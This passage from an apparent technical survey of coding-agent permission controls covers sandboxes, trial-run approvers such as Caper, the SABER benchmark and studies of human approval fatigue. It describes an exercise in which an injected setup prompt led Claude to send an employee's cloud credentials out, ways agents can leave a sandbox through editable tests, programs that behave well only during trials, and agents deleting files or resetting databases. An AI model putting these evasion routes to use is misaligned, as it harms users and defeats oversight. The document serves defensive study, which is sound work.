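Some newer controls limit how a command can use a secret. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a password or access token, and its proxy inserts the real value only in requests to approved hosts, so a command can use the credential but can't read it. This is closer to what a person usually means by letting an agent "use my GitHub login", but an approved host will still accept a harmful request made with the real credential.

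The limits can also stop applying when someone later uses the agent's files outside the sandbox. If a sandboxed agent edits `test.js` and the user then runs `npm test` in their own terminal, the new code runs with all of the user's access. For this reason, OpenAI tells users to treat changes to scripts, build steps and package hooks as sensitive. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on Pillar Security's research into programs outside a sandbox that read an agent's output.

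Both vendors protect the files that would most directly let an agent extend its own permissions. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can't change the agent's settings, even if an explicit rule allows edits. But the vendors can't protect `package.json`, the Makefile or the tests in the same way, because editing them is part of the agent's job.

Limits can also protect people better than their own approval does. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. The prompt also told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Comparing the action with the user's request wouldn't have helped, because the instruction was in the request. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections could have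 stopped the transfer. Even with those limits, the employee might well have agreed if the software had asked them to allow the new address.

Sandbox limits are best understood as a cap on the damage an agent can do. They represent what a person has approved well only if that person would be willing to lose everything within them, or to disclose it to the allowed hosts. A person might accept that for a fresh copy of a public repository with no credentials nearby, but rarely for the only copy of a week's work.

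### When a command needs to leave the sandbox

Some ordinary commands can't work inside a sandbox. Anthropic lists Docker as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, and most database clients fail there because they don't use the proxy. On macOS, git can't reach a server over SSH from inside the sandbox.

Several of these tools act on systems beyond the user's machine. A sandbox that blocks all connections to those systems would have prevented the deleted branches and attempted database migrations in Anthropic's incident log, but it would also stop the agent from doing legitimate work on a remote server or database. Once the user grants an exception, someone has to judge the commands that use it.

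In Claude Code, the model can request that a blocked command run again without the sandbox. In manual mode, the person sees a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". In auto mode, a model approver decides. Another mode, which never prompts, refuses the request. Codex asks a person, or a reviewing model if the user has enabled one, when a command needs to use the network or write outside the locations the sandbox allows.

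The approver then has to judge the command by its text again, without being sure what it will do. Running a command outside the sandbox also usually removes every limit, even though the command may have needed only one exception. For example, a test suite that has to contact a package registry doesn't need permission to write to the home directory.

Granting a command only the access it lacks is better than running it outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, when a sandboxed command contacts a new domain, the command stays in the sandbox while the person decides whether to allow that domain. In auto mode, the model can list the hosts that a command needs, and an approval allows access to them for that command only. Users can also add a writable directory. When a tool needs only one more directory or host, Anthropic recommends these options over taking the tool out of the sandbox.

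If a tool needs more access than the sandbox allows, the user can list commands that always run outside the sandbox. Claude Code matches the text of a command line against this list and removes the sandbox only if every command on the line is listed. A command it fails to recognise stays in the sandbox, so a missed match is safe. Anthropic warns against listing an interpreter or any script in the workspace, because Claude could edit a script and then run it with the user's full access.

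OpenAI's *Auto-review*, on the model approver for Codex, warns that rules letting `python` or `curl` run outside the sandbox often erase its boundary. It recommends narrower rules, such as `["cargo", "test"]`, but that rule can erase the boundary too. `cargo test` compiles and runs a Rust project's tests, which the agent can edit inside the sandbox. Under the recommended rule, the agent can then run those tests outside it, where their code can do anything the user's account can.

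A sandbox can also be designed to allow no exceptions. Cowork originally ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, and no program outside it could exempt a command from its limits. Anthropic contrasted this with Claude Code, where a persuasive injected prompt or a click from a tired user can let a command run without limits. Anthropic later moved the agent's control loop outside the virtual machine because the agent couldn't respond when the machine failed to start, but code the agent writes still runs inside.

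### Whether approving a command should loosen the sandbox

Codex's allow rules also let a command run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's allow rules can too, because a matching rule approves retrying the command without the sandbox, so the person doesn't see the "unsandboxed" prompt.

Suppose a person chose "don't ask again" for `npm test` months ago, and now turns on Claude Code's sandbox to run the agent on an unfamiliar repository. The tests fail because they need something the sandbox blocks, so the model submits the command again to run outside the sandbox. The old rule matches, and the tests run with the person's full access and no prompt. The person had agreed to fewer interruptions, and nothing they saw at the time mentioned the sandbox.

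It would be better if approving a command never silently loosened the sandbox. According to the UT Austin slides, the sandbox determines what the agent can touch, and approvals determine when it must ask. Someone may have good reasons to stop answering approval prompts for the tests while still wanting the tests confined.

Separating the decisions also keeps one mistake from causing another. A sandbox is most useful when a text rule matches something it shouldn't, but it can't help if that match also turns the sandbox off. Li found this failure in one of the agents tested.

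One reasonable objection is that Codex already runs most commands inside its sandbox without asking, so a rule that only allowed a command to run there would do very little. Users write Codex rules largely to let commands run outside the sandbox, as OpenAI says at the start of its documentation on rules. OpenAI also argues that an exception for one command is often better than widening the sandbox for all of them. That is a fair argument for a tool such as `gh`, which needs the network and doesn't run the project's code.

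Someone who has allowed `docker compose *` presumably wants it to work, but it can't run inside Claude Code's sandbox. If they have to approve running it outside the sandbox every time, they may turn the sandbox off altogether, which would be worse than making one exception.

These objections justify having exceptions but not hiding them. The software could save permission to skip the prompt and permission to leave the sandbox as separate rules, and show the second as a separate choice. A user who wants Docker to run outside the sandbox would make that choice once. An old approval for `npm test` would let the command skip the prompt but not leave the sandbox.

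Claude Code already supports most of this. A user can add an ask rule for the parameter that turns the sandbox off, and this rule takes precedence over any matching allow rule. A stricter setting disables the retry outside the sandbox, so only commands on the user's list of exceptions can run there while the sandbox is on. Neither is the default. The strict setting is probably right for an agent that works overnight, because nobody is there to answer a prompt and a failed command can wait until morning.

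## Approving effects observed in a trial run

Some systems run a command reversibly first, then ask a human to approve the result. They do this because a workspace sandbox doesn't distinguish between deleting `build/` and deleting `src/`, but once `make clean` has run, anyone can see which directory it deleted.

Such an approval concerns *observed* effects, which are the file changes the command made and the connections it attempted. *Permitted* effects are those a rule or sandbox allows. *Predicted* effects are those a person or model expects after reading the command and perhaps the Makefile. In workspace A, a sandbox might permit any change to the project, and a user might predict that `make clean` will delete `build/`, but a trial run would show that it deletes `src/` and `.git/`.

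### Previews in the shell

Many programs have a dry-run option that lists what they would do. The option usually runs separate code that skips the real work, so its output is a prediction. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues) compares the dry runs of five programs with real runs. The dry runs matched the real runs, except that one program's renames appeared differently and rsync, a program for copying files, left effects out of its log. Other programs, such as `find`, have no dry run.

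*maybe* (p-e-w, 2016), an older tool that is no longer maintained, is meant to preview the effects of any command. When a program tries to change a file, *maybe* blocks the system call but returns a success code. It then lists the blocked operations and offers to run the command again without blocking them. The second run may not match the list, because a program can check whether its deletion worked and act differently if it didn't. The project warns against using the tool on untrusted code.

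Keeping the results of the first run avoids this problem. In *Practical and effective sandboxing for non-root users*, Kim and Zeldovich ran a program on a temporary layer above the real file system and let the user choose which changes to keep. Lamprou and colleagues' tool, `try`, works similarly on Linux. Someone who typed `try make clean` in workspace A would see `src/` and `.git/` listed as deleted and could discard the changes, leaving both directories intact.

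People who used `try` often discarded changes when a command wrote outside the expected directory or affected more files than expected. They could also keep only some changes, though this can leave files in an inconsistent state, for example if someone keeps a new file but not the directory that holds it. Lamprou and colleagues designed the tool to protect against accidents, not against programs that try to escape it.

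### How Caper decides

With `try`, a person has to read a list of changes after each command. Caper, from Wu and colleagues, gives that job to a model approver. The agent works inside a Docker container, and Caper handles each shell command in five steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command in the container with the network off, and records the system calls of every process the command starts. It holds back the output from the agent.
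3. It condenses this record into a report of at most 8 KB.
4. The approver reads the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report. It allows or blocks the command and gives a short reason.
5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The third step is necessary because the raw record is long (a median of 62.5 KB in one test) and mostly describes routine work such as loading libraries. Caper reports lasting changes to files, attempted connections, output, and reads of files that probably hold secrets. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. For each connection or piece of output, it also lists what the same process had already read, since the data may have come from there. If the report is still too long, Caper groups files by directory and then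 replaces details with counts. The median report was 0.9 KB.

In one recorded case, the agent ran a project script, `check-deps.py`, that was supposed to check dependencies. The report showed that the script had read the credentials in `.env` and then tried to contact outside addresses. The approver blocked the command. Caper had held back the output, so nothing the script printed had reached the agent.

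For `make clean && make` in workspace B, the report would show changes only in `build/`, and the approver would presumably allow the command. In workspace A, the report would list `src/` and `.git/` as deleted, so the approver should block the command, and Caper would restore both directories. The agent could then read the Makefile and delete `build/` directly.

In Wang's notation, the trial run gives $E(c,\sigma)$ for the current workspace, except for effects that need the network. The approver must still judge whether those effects fall within $\mathrm{Perm}_G(c)$. Caper keeps the run it observed, so nobody can change the Makefile between the check and the real run.

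Caper would also run the hook in Wang's commit experiment, because git starts the hook. But git stores commits in compressed form, so it might not be obvious from the report that the commit included the notes.

### Results on SABER

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents 716 tasks that each give an agent a project and a reasonable request. In 289 of them, a project file or a tool's output contains malicious instructions. Another 186 have no attacker, but the agent might choose a dangerous shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. The other 241 contain a sign that the request is unsafe in that workspace, for instance because the database is in production.

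Rules check each run for harmful commands and changes, and a model looks for harm that the rules miss. Hu and colleagues tested 13 models without an approver. Between 54.7% and 84.7% of runs caused harm, excluding those where the model was unable to do the task or refused needlessly. The average was almost as high in tasks without an attacker (68.3%) as in those with malicious instructions (70.1%), so an approver also has to catch the agent's own bad choices.

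Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six other systems on the 682 tasks that need only a shell. They also built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly damages a file. Each of these tasks has a harmless counterpart.

| | SABER: harm | SABER: completed safely | Hidden harm: harm | Hidden harm: completed safely | Twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approver | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
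| Five approvers that read only text | 14.8–18.8% | 44.0–53.1% | 62.7–94.1% | 2.0–18.6% | 0–15.7% |
| YoloFS, which lets the agent undo changes | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The 19.7% harm rate without an approver is far below the rates Hu and colleagues found, partly because Wu and colleagues used a different model as the agent. They also counted all tasks and corrected some of the judging rules, one of which had treated a search for the word `scp` as running the program. Even with the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the harm rate was 52.7% in their test, compared with about 69% of all runs in the original study. Under the original rules, Caper still had the lowest harm rate, at 9.0%, compared with at least 16.0% for the others.

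Caper made agents safer on SABER, but they safely completed fewer tasks with it than with no approver. They declined or paused 19.1% of the tasks before doing harm, compared with 9.1% without an approver. Caper blocked at least one command in 79% of tasks. Every SABER task contains some hazard, so these results can't show how many of the blocks were unnecessary.

### Why the harmless twins matter

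Pairing each dangerous task with a harmless twin shows whether an approver prevents harm only by blocking everything, which would make it useless. The two tasks have the same request, command and project files, except for the tool's code. In one pair, the user asks the agent to deploy a project by running `./run.sh`. Both versions of the script copy the files, but the dangerous one also replaces the source code with a comment.

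As with the two workspaces, an approver that can't see the code or its effects can't tell a dangerous task from its harmless twin. Claude Code's auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the matching command in 3.9% of the twins. Caper blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the twins.

Wu and colleagues also gave Caper's approver predicted effects instead of observed ones. A model predicted the effects by reading the command and up to 16 of the files it led to.

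| What the approver saw besides the command and conversation | Harm | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Predicted effects | 3.9% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| Observed effects | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions prevented harm at least as well as observations did. Four tasks were harmed with predictions and eight with observations, a difference too small to show that predictions are safer. But predictions didn't reduce needless blocks, because the approver remained unsure what the command would do. When the tool was a compiled program, which the predicting model couldn't read, the approver blocked every harmless twin. Most commands in ordinary work are harmless, so a user would often notice the extra blocks.

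The test is easier than real approval in one respect, because the hidden harm never affects a file that the request names or produces. The approver only has to notice damage to an unrelated file. When given the report, the approver did even better if it saw only the command and not the conversation, with a harm rate of 1.0% and no twins blocked. Wu and colleagues left out 39 possible tasks in which the user asks to move files and the tool deletes the originals. Those tasks might have been a harder test of whether the approver understood the request.

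A weak approver also gains less from better evidence. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker model as the approver, showing it the observed effects cut the share of twins it blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

### Leaving the decision to the agent and the user

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved a loss that was at least partly permanent. Their system, YoloFS, is a Linux file system that *stages* an agent's changes, keeping them separate from the real files until the user commits or discards them.

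YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state before the user sees anything. Staging can't undo a process having read a secret, so YoloFS can prompt the user before a process opens a protected file. By default, it prompts for files in the user's home directory but not for files in the project.

In a test with 11 commands that had hidden destructive effects, Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the changes as part of the task. For example, it noticed that a deployment script had deleted `src/` but treated this as normal. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them.

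YoloFS did worse in Wu and colleagues' test, where 35.3% of the tasks with hidden harm ended with damage. The agent never undid anything in 36 of the 102 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm. The agent that chose a command may be a poor judge of its results, so Caper's separate approver seems to be an advantage. But the comparison understates what YoloFS offers, because Wu and colleagues reproduced only the part that the agent uses and judged the staged files without a person reviewing them. The 35.3% therefore measures how often the agent would have handed damaged files to the user, who might have rejected them.

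An earlier proposal lets actions take effect before a person reviews them. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people can often judge an outcome more easily than the code that will produce it. GoEX pairs an action with another that reverses it, such as deleting a Slack message the agent has just sent. Either a developer or a model can write the reversing action. For files and databases, GoEX can instead use git or the database's own transactions, which are more reliable than an undo command that a model writes.

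Deleting a Slack message doesn't undo its effects if someone has already read it. For irreversible actions, such as sending an email, Patil and colleagues fall back on limiting what the agent can reach. They also suggest that online services offer previews, so a user can approve a result before the service makes it final.

Users may be able to undo less than they expect. In Claude Code, a user can rewind edits that the agent made with its editing tools, but Anthropic warns that this doesn't cover files changed by shell commands, so rewinding wouldn't bring back the `src/` directory that `make clean` deleted.

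### Acts on other machines

Restoring a snapshot undoes only changes to what the snapshot contains, so it can't undo a request that has reached another machine. Wu and colleagues therefore turned the network off during trial runs. With the network off, however, a trial of `git push` can only fail. Running the command again with the network on would be a new run, and the trial would not have shown its effects on the server.

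They suggest sending the traffic to a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder. An approver could then see what a command was about to send. But a command that depends on a real response may behave differently when it receives a placeholder. They also think a system could allow downloads from package registries, because the files are saved in the container and a rollback removes them.

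This limit matters for several of the incidents Anthropic reported. A trial run could show the approver that an agent was trying to contact a production database, but not which records a migration would destroy there. Caper did much better in one test with a local database, whose file shrank from 32 KB to 20 KB during a migration. The approver blocked the command, and the agent then made a backup and ran only the script it needed. SABER can't show how well trial runs handle remote systems, because it uses simulated network services.

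### Effects that appear later

A command can do damage after the trial has ended. An agent might install a git hook that runs at the next commit, or add a line to `test.js` that takes effect only when someone runs the tests. Caper's approver has instructions to look for changes like these. If the agent later triggers the hook, Caper observes that command too. But Caper, like a sandbox, doesn't cover tests that the user runs in their own terminal.

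A program may also behave differently after the trial run because of the date, chance or its environment. An attacker could write a program that behaves well only in the trial, or spread a harmful change over several commands that each look innocent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Neither of their tests included an attacker who adapts to Caper, so their results are better evidence about careless agents and ordinary hidden damage than about a determined attacker.

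### Reports too long to read

Some commands have too many effects for anyone to check. When Zhong and colleagues tried YoloFS on a series of changes to the Linux kernel, the final commit contained more than 100,000 files. Lamprou and colleagues found that long lists of changes can overwhelm users, and added a module that uses a language model to summarise the changes and point out sensitive directories.

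Every summary leaves things out, and even small omissions can matter. When Wu and colleagues removed the changed lines from Caper's reports, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. Nearly all the extra harm came from overwritten files, because a list of files makes a deletion obvious but shows a ruined file like any other modified one. In a large build, Caper's size limit could presumably hide a damaged file in the same way, because the file would appear only as part of a count.

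### One approved run and the next

Approval of an observed run applies only to that run. This works for the first of the four tests, because `make clean` produces a different report in each workspace. It also handles the second and third fairly well, since the report describes the same deletion however the agent worded the command, and includes the programs that `make` starts. But the software saves no rule, so the next run needs a new decision.

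This is practical in Caper because a model decides whether to approve each command. The trial adds about half a second to an allowed command, and the model usually takes about three seconds to decide. A person doing the same job would get a prompt for every command and have more to read each time than without the trial.

Software could instead save the effects that a person accepted. After someone approves one run of `make clean`, the software might store "deletes files only in `build/`", run the command in a trial each time, and ask again only if the trial changed anything else. `try` can already select changes by path, which is part of what this would require. This rule would work well for `make clean`, which should affect the same directory every time. It would be much less useful for a code formatter, which may properly rewrite any source file, because the list of changed files would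 look the same whether the formatter worked correctly or ruined them.

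## What people notice when they approve

A list of changed files helps only if somebody reads it, and the same is true of a command or a saved rule. Agent software records a click on "Yes" as a decision, but there is reason to doubt that every click involves one. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person consents to an action only if they grasp what it is.
2. Frequent prompts wear down attention, so people approve actions without grasping them.
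3. Many of the approvals that software records therefore carry little consent.

The claim about grasping is too strong. Manson's Scottish syringe example shows that people can permit things they don't know about, and a developer who clicks "Yes" without reading may be deliberately leaving the details to the agent. That developer has still consented to the ordinary steps of the task, but they did so when they assigned it. The prompt was meant for checking whether they also accept this particular command.

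Dougherty's view that consent depends on evidence suggests a way to measure what the click adds. A click is good evidence only if people approve acceptable actions much more often than unacceptable ones:

$$\text{strength of a click} = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{acceptable action})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{unacceptable action})}$$

At a ratio of 1, people approve both equally often, and the click tells the software nothing.

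### Why a high approval rate proves little

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic had reported earlier in the year. Anthropic took the new figure as a sign that many people click by reflex. It also said that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which weakens that inference. If 3 in every 100 proposed commands are bad, someone who judges every prompt correctly will approve 97%, and so will someone who reads nothing and refuses 3 in 100 at random. The rise from 93% is also ambiguous, since newer models may propose fewer bad commands.

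The same users rejected 39% of plans, in which the agent describes in ordinary words how it intends to do a task, so they clearly don't accept everything the agent shows them. But the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure attention alone. A plan contains many choices, any of which can be a reason to reject it, and users may reject a plan just to ask for changes. A command is usually a small step in work they have already agreed to.

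### One dangerous command among routine ones

A better test is to show people a command they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its model approver. Its published totals imply this breakdown:

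| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Model approver blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Model approver allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the model approver blocked 89%. Even if the testers approved every harmless command, they were at most 1/0.864, or about 1.16, times as likely to approve a harmless command as a dangerous one. If a command had a 50% chance of being acceptable before the click, their approval would raise that chance to at most about 54%.

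There are good reasons not to apply that number directly to ordinary work. The testers were in a test environment, so they had little to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing there could do real damage. Anthropic also sells the model approver that did better. It did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the model approver refused in this experiment, and an approver that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, the testers approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, so people would have to be far more careful in their own projects for their approval to mean much.

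The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that repetition reduces attention. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command, so fatigue during the session can't explain most of the approvals. The testers may have brought a habit of approving commands from earlier work, trusted the agent, or read the command without recognising the danger, and shorter sessions wouldn't fix any of these.

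### Habituation in older warnings and in code review

*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring, and security researchers studied it long before coding agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of this work, which found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens that appeared when they installed an app, and that people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a later project that combined brain imaging, eye tracking and field experiments found that repeated exposure to security warnings can reduce attention.

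The Android research found problems with both attention and understanding. Showing fewer prompts might help people pay attention, but it wouldn't teach them what a permission means.

The best long-term evidence for coding agents comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by agents, covering 11,429 reviews. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews. Approval of pull requests written by humans fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

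Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, but they can't rule out that reviewers commented less because the agents' code improved. Reviewing a pull request is also slower and more deliberate than answering a permission prompt.

Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners about permission prompts in 18 interviews and then in a survey, where 107 people answered the questions about permissions. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. About a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar.

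In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. People may overstate how careful they are, or they may look harder and still miss the problem.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 36 programmers, suggests that reviewing an agent's work is often not enough to catch its mistakes. A coding agent sometimes produced defective code that passed the available checks, and participants were often highly confident while missing the defects. They ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, or misread evidence that did. They readily found defects that caused a visible failure, but a person approving a dangerous command sees no such failure before it runs.

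### Careful with code, less careful with actions

A survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), *From Delegation to Action Approval*, suggests that carelessness at the approval prompt is not limited to careless developers, so training those developers or restricting what they may approve would probably not be enough to prevent it. Wu and colleagues recruited users of coding agents in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. They received 583 submissions and kept 203, discarding many because they had been completed implausibly fast. Respondents lived in 25 countries, though nearly two-thirds were in the United States.

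The survey asked how often people approved seven types of action without close review. Of the respondents, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

Among the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be chance. Developers who review code carefully therefore don't seem much more likely to review approval prompts carefully. That matters because a command can delete a database or read a password without leaving a trace in the code that the developer later reviews.

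Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents.

These answers don't show that the approvals were mistakes. Wu, Wermke and colleagues point out that a quick "Yes" can be reasonable for a familiar or low-risk action, and they treat it as a habit rather than an error. The answers are also self-reports, and the survey didn't ask about saved rules, which determine the prompts a person sees.

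Some respondents may have supervised in another way, since 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command as a reason. Like the rejected plans, these answers suggest that people are better at noticing an agent's wrong goal than a dangerous command. Watching can reasonably replace approval when the person can undo the result, but not when a command has already deleted the only copy of something.

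### What the prompt shows

A prompt can show several things, and people are not equally good at judging them.

**The command text** is exact, but people need to know the shell and the program to understand it. Even an expert can't tell from the text alone what a command like `make clean` will do.

**The agent's description**, such as "Run the test suite", is much easier to read than the command itself. But the agent writes it, and a mistaken or compromised agent can misdescribe its command. Anthropic removes these descriptions from what its model approver reads, partly so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Claude Code doesn't remove them from the prompts that people answer.

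**A diff** shows the lines that an edit adds and removes. It is exact and familiar to programmers. In the survey, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review, though they may simply be more careful people. Diffs become hard to judge as they grow, and 55% of respondents found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. For a shell command, the software can't show an actual diff until after a trial run.

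**A plan** is probably the easiest thing to judge, because the person knows what they want. But an agent can carry out a sensible plan badly. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking a web agent's work. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. People who missed errors were also more confident when they used it. Each of the three studies had only 12 participants, so small benefits could have gone unnoticed.

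**Effects** come closest to what a person needs to decide about, but Wu and colleagues tested Caper's reports on a model approver, not on people. Wu, Wermke and colleagues hypothesize that previews of effects improve human decisions, but leave that for others to test.

### Comparing displays

Nobody appears to have compared all five in a study of people who use coding agents. In the closest experiment, Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers approval decisions about email, cloud documents and purchasing. In one case, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

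Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests. The last column applies the ratio defined above to the results:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Strength of a click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.7 |
| The exact action and its arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 2.1 |
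| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 2.7 |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 3.6 |

More information made the clicks better evidence of approval, but people took longer and refused a few requests needlessly. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but this is uncertain because the adjusted difference was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the two fuller displays.

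Staying alert was easier for these volunteers than it usually is for a developer, because they made only 12 decisions and half the requests were harmful. Even with the best display, they still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take nearly half an hour, so a developer who got that many in a day would probably stop reading them.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested prompts that described each action's effects in plain language, stating the data, recipient or amount involved. The 113 participants, who didn't work in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the request.

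Some of those approvals were probably genuine consent. Of the people in that group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. They could tell the two apart, and accepting a helpful step they hadn't requested is a good use of a prompt. About three-quarters of their decisions matched preferences they had stated beforehand. They were much more likely to know what they were agreeing to than the testers who approved dangerous commands.

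Another group could set standing rules in advance and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which only postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. When prompted about an extra action under those rules, they approved it 66.8% of the time. People reported a high sense of control under every arrangement Yan tested, including this one, which blocked the fewest extra actions. Feeling in control is therefore poor evidence that a person is exercising control.

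### Turning clicks into saved rules

The argument about consent is strongest for routine prompts that show little more than a command. Approving such a prompt may show that the person wants the task to continue, but not that they accept the command. The argument is weaker when the prompt describes an effect the person cares about and they have time to read it.

This is a particular problem for saved rules. When someone clicks "don't ask again" to get past a prompt, the software applies one hurried answer to every later match. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may be tired or in a hurry. If an agent offers to save a rule after someone has approved the same command ten times, that person may have already stopped reading the prompts. It would be better to suggest the rule at the end of the session, with a list of what the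 command changed each time it ran.

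## Letting a model judge whether the task covers the command

People reject an agent's plans far more often than its permission prompts, which suggests that they judge the task more carefully than the commands. An agent can therefore treat the user's request as the approval and have a model decide whether each command falls within it. The conversation then represents what the user has approved. In Wang's notation, the model must infer $\mathrm{Perm}_G(c)$, the effects the user permits, from a request such as "Fix the login bug and make sure the tests pass".

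Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to judge whether the task covers a command. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code now start in auto mode unless somebody has chosen another mode.

### Which actions the approver reviews

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies deny and ask rules, as usual. The agent can then read and search files, and edit files inside the project directory, without the approver's review. Anthropic exempts these edits because it expects users to check them through version control. The approver reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web fetches, calls to outside tools and the start of any subagent.

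Allow rules for particular commands keep working, so `npm test` runs without review if the user has allowed it. But while auto mode is on, Claude Code sets aside rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as `python *`, because they would let the potentially most damaging commands bypass the approver. The distinction is approximate, since `npm test` can also run arbitrary code. Anthropic offers a setting that suspends every allow rule for the shell, but this adds a delay before each command.

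The review has two steps. The first is a fast check in which the model answers yes or no to whether to block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is no, the action runs. Otherwise, the model rereads the same material and reasons through the case before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, the fast check alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the slower check reduced this to 0.4%.

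The approver's instructions, written in ordinary prose, list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, turning off logging or searching for credentials the user never mentioned. The approver must also treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction. The approver judges commands joined by `&&` as one action, so it can catch a harmful combination.

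A user's explicit request can override most of these rules, but not the ones Anthropic calls hard denials, such as the ban on sending secrets to an outside address. Making that ban absolute seems sensible after the internal exercise in which an employee unknowingly pasted in a request to send secrets out.

### What the approver reads

The approver reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's `CLAUDE.md` file, where people write standing instructions such as "never force push". Claude Code removes the agent's prose, because a mistaken or compromised agent could argue that the user had already agreed. It also removes tool results, since most prompt injections arrive in files and web pages.

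Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs for the approver. Including the agent's prose and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it caught the most overeager actions but also blocked things the user had plainly requested.

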